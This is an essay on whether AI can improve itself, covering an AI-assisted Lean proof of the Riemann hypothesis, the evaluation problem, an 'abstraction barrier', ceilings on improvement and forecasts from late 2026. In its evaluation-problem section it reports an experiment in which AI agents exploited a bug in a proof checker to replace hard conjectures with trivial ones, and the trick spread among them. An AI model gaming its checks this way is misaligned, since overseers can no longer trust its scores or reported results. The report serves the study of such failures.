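The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists the four questions that their checks covered, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the Riemann hypothesis?
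- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement, and not some other one?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final checking?

People have to answer the first question by reading the statement, but it is tiny compared with the proof. The computer checks the rest, so mathematicians can trust the result before any of them understands it. On the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician posted a human-written, 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

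The Riemann proof is better evidence of what an expert and an AI system can do together than of what AI can do alone. Alpöge worked on it with Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The more than 370 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October involved much less guidance, since most came from a single prompt. Both cases show that AI with a strong judge of its work can solve problems that had defeated human experts.

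Finding proofs is only part of mathematics. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry." Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He also thinks the ability matters less in AI research, because mathematicians mainly want to understand something, whereas an AI company will accept a training method that works even if nobody knows why. Trying thousands of ideas and combining methods from neighbouring fields could therefore be more useful in AI than in mathematics.

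Even in mathematics, more results may not bring more progress. In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) imagines, but doesn't predict, a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics and progress stalls anyway. Proofs in Lean are easy to store and reuse, so later AI systems can build on them. For people to build on them too, someone has to extract the ideas from 17 million lines of code.

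### The evaluation problem

Genewein and colleagues doubt that developers can keep supplying good enough tests. They call this the evaluation problem. A loop that improves AI needs frequent, precise scores for general ability, even where people can no longer produce a better answer for comparison. Without them, progress may stall, or the AI may get better at exploiting flaws in the tests.

They describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. When the problems became difficult, one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. So even in mathematics the proof checker needs protection, which is why Buzzard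 includes his first and fourth questions.

In subjects without a proof checker, a good test may not exist. Some ideas also take a very long time to turn out to be useful, which Patel discussed in an interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos. Riemann described the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and Einstein used it for general relativity in 1915, a 61-year delay that is too long for scoring ideas in a training run.

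Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI could create better tests automatically, for example by having systems compete or set problems for one another. Developers could also use open-ended goals such as scientific progress, but those give feedback slowly and infrequently. AI referees might catch cheating, as the objecting agents did, if the rules gave them the power to act. None of these approaches yet provides a practical test of general ability above the human level.

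*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses a similar objection from Cindy Wu, who wrote that defining a good measure is most of the work of building general AI. Patel thinks AI research already has good measures, such as pretraining loss. Others could be how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Gains on narrow measures have also carried over to other tasks before. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to work well for text and images of all kinds.

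Patel also commissioned a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the data improvements came from filtering and from artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other subjects. This is a reasonable answer for pretraining. But Patel also says that GPT-6 can't edit his videos even though it can solve Millennium Prize problems, so gains don't spread to everything, or at least not quickly.

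### The abstraction barrier

AI's training data could be another limit. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, argues that AI trained on human writing receives the world already divided into human concepts, such as force and cause. It can combine these concepts in new ways but may be unable to form new basic ones from raw observation. He believes this requires an agent with experiences, which can connect symbols to physical reality. If this "abstraction barrier" exists, AI might surpass people in speed and memory but not in the depth of its ideas.

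Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could work out general relativity. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an easier version that he calls the Einstein Test (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). An AI would pass if it could arrive at general relativity knowing only what people knew in 1911.

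The pre-Newton example is weaker evidence against AI than it seems, because no person of that time could have done it either. Humanity needed more than two centuries, many scientists and many measurements. A fairer test would let a large group of AI systems make observations and build on one another's work. AlphaZero is a partial counterexample, since it found strong moves without learning from human games, but people had supplied the board, the pieces and the goal. The Riemann proof doesn't settle the matter, because it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which could mean that AI is extremely good at combining human ideas.

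Genewein and colleagues themselves reply that many copies of an AI working together might far exceed human ability even if each copy stays behind the barrier, and that an AI that learns by acting in the world might get past it. In the second case, though, the loop could run no faster than the experiments needed to test new concepts about nature.

### When a score reaches infinity

A system that stops making mistakes has an infinite average time between them, even if its tasks are easy. Engineers call this average the mean time between failures. In a paper for Forethought, Ord uses it to show that one measure of AI can grow towards infinity while general ability does not.

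Suppose that an AI system does one-hour tasks and gets 90% of them right, and that its success rate rises by one percentage point a month. At first it fails about once every 10 hours. After five months it fails once every 20 hours, after nine months once every 100, and after ten months never. If $A$ is the mean time between failures in hours and $t$ is the number of months, then

$$A = \frac{1}{0.1 - 0.01t} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = 0.01A^2$$

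This is singular growth with an exponent of 2. Yet the success rate has only climbed steadily from 90% to 100%, and the system may still be unable to do anything except those tasks. Ord compares this to the first mathematical description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates.

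The same warning applies to effective compute, which many models of an intelligence explosion use. Even with unlimited effective compute, today's kind of AI might do badly at work where there is no clear way to rate the results, so an explosion in effective compute could leave people better than AI at some tasks.

### Where improvement could stop

Ord lists several ceilings that a self-improving AI could reach.

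| Ceiling | Why AI might get no further |
|---|---|
| The AI that starts the loop | Its own flaws may stop it from finding the next improvement |
| Training data | People never write down much of what they know |
| The type of algorithm | The best neural network may be far worse than the best possible program |
| The type of hardware | The best silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
| Resources | The solar system has one star, and the galaxy has about 200 billion |
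| Intelligence itself | A perfect reasoner would still need experiments and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead |

The highest limits on AI's abilities are probably far above human level. No computer will ever search every possible game of chess, for example, but chess programs became superhuman long before they came close to perfect play. Gaps in the training data, or flaws in the AI that starts the loop, are more likely to keep AI below human level on particular tasks. Since these limits affect some abilities more than others, a fast loop will most likely produce AI that is far better than people at some tasks and still worse at others, at least for a while.

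### What forecasters expected in November 2026

Patel used to think that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and that by 2030 it would be at least as good as the best experts in every field. The 2030 forecast depends almost entirely on AI improving AI. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

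On 25 November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of Genewein's co-authors, gave a provisional 65% chance that "minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, according to Digg. He means AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can, a much lower bar than Patel's. Legg has named dates around 2028 for more than a decade, since long before AI could help with AI research, so his forecast seems to depend much less on the loop.

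Two days later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They disagreed about how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%.

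| Forecaster | Forecast | How far it rests on AI improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Almost entirely |
| Legg | 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 | Apparently little |
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% chance of AI better than any expert before 2029 | Almost entirely |
| Erdil | Around 20% chance of the same, and a median date of 2040 for full automation | The 20% does, but the 2040 date need not |

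Legg and Erdil could both be right, because an AI with typical human abilities need not be able to do every job. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the software loop. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep finding large improvements on a fixed stock of chips, and gives this at most a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years because he thinks the evidence for it is weak. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress would then probably speed up a lot. He expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as its need for so much data, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

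Past forecasts are a reason to take the early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But the comparison covered forecasts of rapid progress, not forecasts of a loop that keeps accelerating without more chips.

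Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. For the same year, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.
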